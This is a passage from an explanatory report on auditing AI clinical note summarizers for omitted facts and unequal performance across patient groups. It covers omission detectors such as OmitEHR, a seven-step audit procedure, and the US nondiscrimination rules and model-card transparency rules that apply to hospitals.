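Both methods still missed most omissions. They failed when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the conclusion cited a finding that had been removed from the examination section.

To keep costs realistic, the eight original judges had to answer without reasoning first, so a judge allowed to reason might do better. Two of them also performed somewhat better with a model from another company. Physicians also missed most of the planted errors when they reviewed AI-drafted messages in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite. They caught only about a quarter to a third, but they caught omissions about as often as other mistakes.

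An omission detector's errors, like those of a detector for stigmatizing language, usually make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose 30% of one group's summaries and 20% of another's omit something important. With the single prompt's error rates, the auditor would flag about 15.4% and 12.3% of the summaries, respectively, so the 10-point gap would look like about 3 points. This assumes the detector works equally well for both groups, which the auditor needs to check.

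OmitEHR, the omission detector by Lin and colleagues, does not need a complete list of facts. In the review of 25 summaries, the two clinicians judged its ten strongest candidates for each summary, along with ten from a system that used a general model to judge importance:

| Confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
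| Confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

Checking a summary with OmitEHR takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents. But the study does not show what share of all omissions OmitEHR finds, because nobody searched the full records for the ones it missed. OmitEHR checks 100 sentences from each record, which include only about half of the sentences reflected in the clinician's own summary. All the admissions in the study came from one hospital's internal medicine service.

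OmitEHR was trained on clinicians' choices, so it may fail to flag missing details about housing or missing details that matter only in porphyria. An auditor who uses it should add a list of facts that the summary must keep, even if clinicians usually leave them out.

### A short audit procedure

Together, these corrections suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose the groups, the main comparison and the smallest gap that would matter, and calculate how many patients the audit needs.
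2. Check the recorded groups against patients' own answers in a sample.
3. List the facts that each summary should keep, using the source notes and written criteria. For the invented patient with porphyria, these would include the diagnosis, the pending urine test, the plan for hemin, the antibiotic her doctor stopped, the shelter and the outdated address.
4. Run the summarizer with the settings the hospital uses. Summarize some records several times unchanged to measure the noise floor. To test race or gender, also run versions that differ only in that attribute.
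5. Check each fact separately and record whether it is present, missing or changed. Look separately for unsupported statements and stigmatizing wording.
6. Have clinicians review a random sample from every group, including summaries that the software passed, to find out whether the software makes more mistakes for some groups.
7. Report the results for each group with confidence intervals, the noise floor and the number of comparisons. Give the gap both before and after adjusting for differences in illness and record length.

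Screening 1,130 summaries with OmitEHR, enough for two groups of 565, would cost about $34 to $147. Clinicians' time will cost far more, so it makes sense to use it for the checks that software does badly.

An audit of an AI scribe has to check the transcript before the note. Ekstrom recommends measuring speech recognition errors by language, accent and dialect, then checking whether the software attributes remarks to the right speaker, and finally looking for omissions. If a symptom is missing from the note, the auditor can then tell whether the software transcribed it incorrectly or the language model left it out.

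### What guidelines and US rules require

TRIPOD-LLM, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, is a reporting guideline for studies that use large language models, including research on summarizers. It does not require hospitals to test the products they buy. Bellibatlu and colleagues followed it but developed their own procedure for reporting the noise floor.

US law places duties on hospitals themselves. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of a 2024 rule, available on govinfo, applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, organizations that use such tools must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination.

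The rule probably covers at least some summarizers. The definition quoted in Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* includes technology used "to support clinical decision-making", and even a paper flowchart for triage can count. A tool that writes summaries for a doctor to read before choosing a treatment seems to fit, but one that only prepares bills probably doesn't.

This part of the rule, § 92.210, is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. According to a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), those provisions do not include § 92.210, and the rest of the rule still applies. Because the government can't enforce the provisions the court struck down, gender-expansive patients could have less protection if a summarizer misgenders them.

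Housing status is not a protected characteristic under this rule, so a hospital whose summarizer does worse for homeless patients would break the rule only if the problem also amounted to discrimination by race, disability or another protected characteristic. Some rare diseases may qualify as disabilities.

A separate federal rule requires transparency, but the government is removing it. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to give users a model card with 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these include the intended patients, known risks, training data and performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that developers must disclose whether the tool uses demographic data or social determinants of health.

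It is less clear whether this requirement covers summarizers. The definition in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts with technology that "supports decision-making", but the typical examples are sepsis alerts and risk scores. The requirement also covers only tools supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A summarizer that a hospital built itself would not need a model card.

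On October 28, 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) published the final rule that cuts these requirements, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule eliminates the model cards. It takes effect on December 27, 60 days after publication, except for some parts that take effect on January 1, 2027, so the old requirement still formally applies in early December.

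When ONC proposed removing the model card requirements, it argued that model cards had not been shown to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. ONC later dropped more than half of its proposed cuts to certification criteria but kept this one.

Hospitals will therefore keep their duty under section 1557 but lose a source of information that could have helped them meet it. They can still ask for test results before buying a summarizer. Ekstrom recommends that vendors publish performance data by patient group as a routine condition of deployment, and a hospital could require this in its contract.
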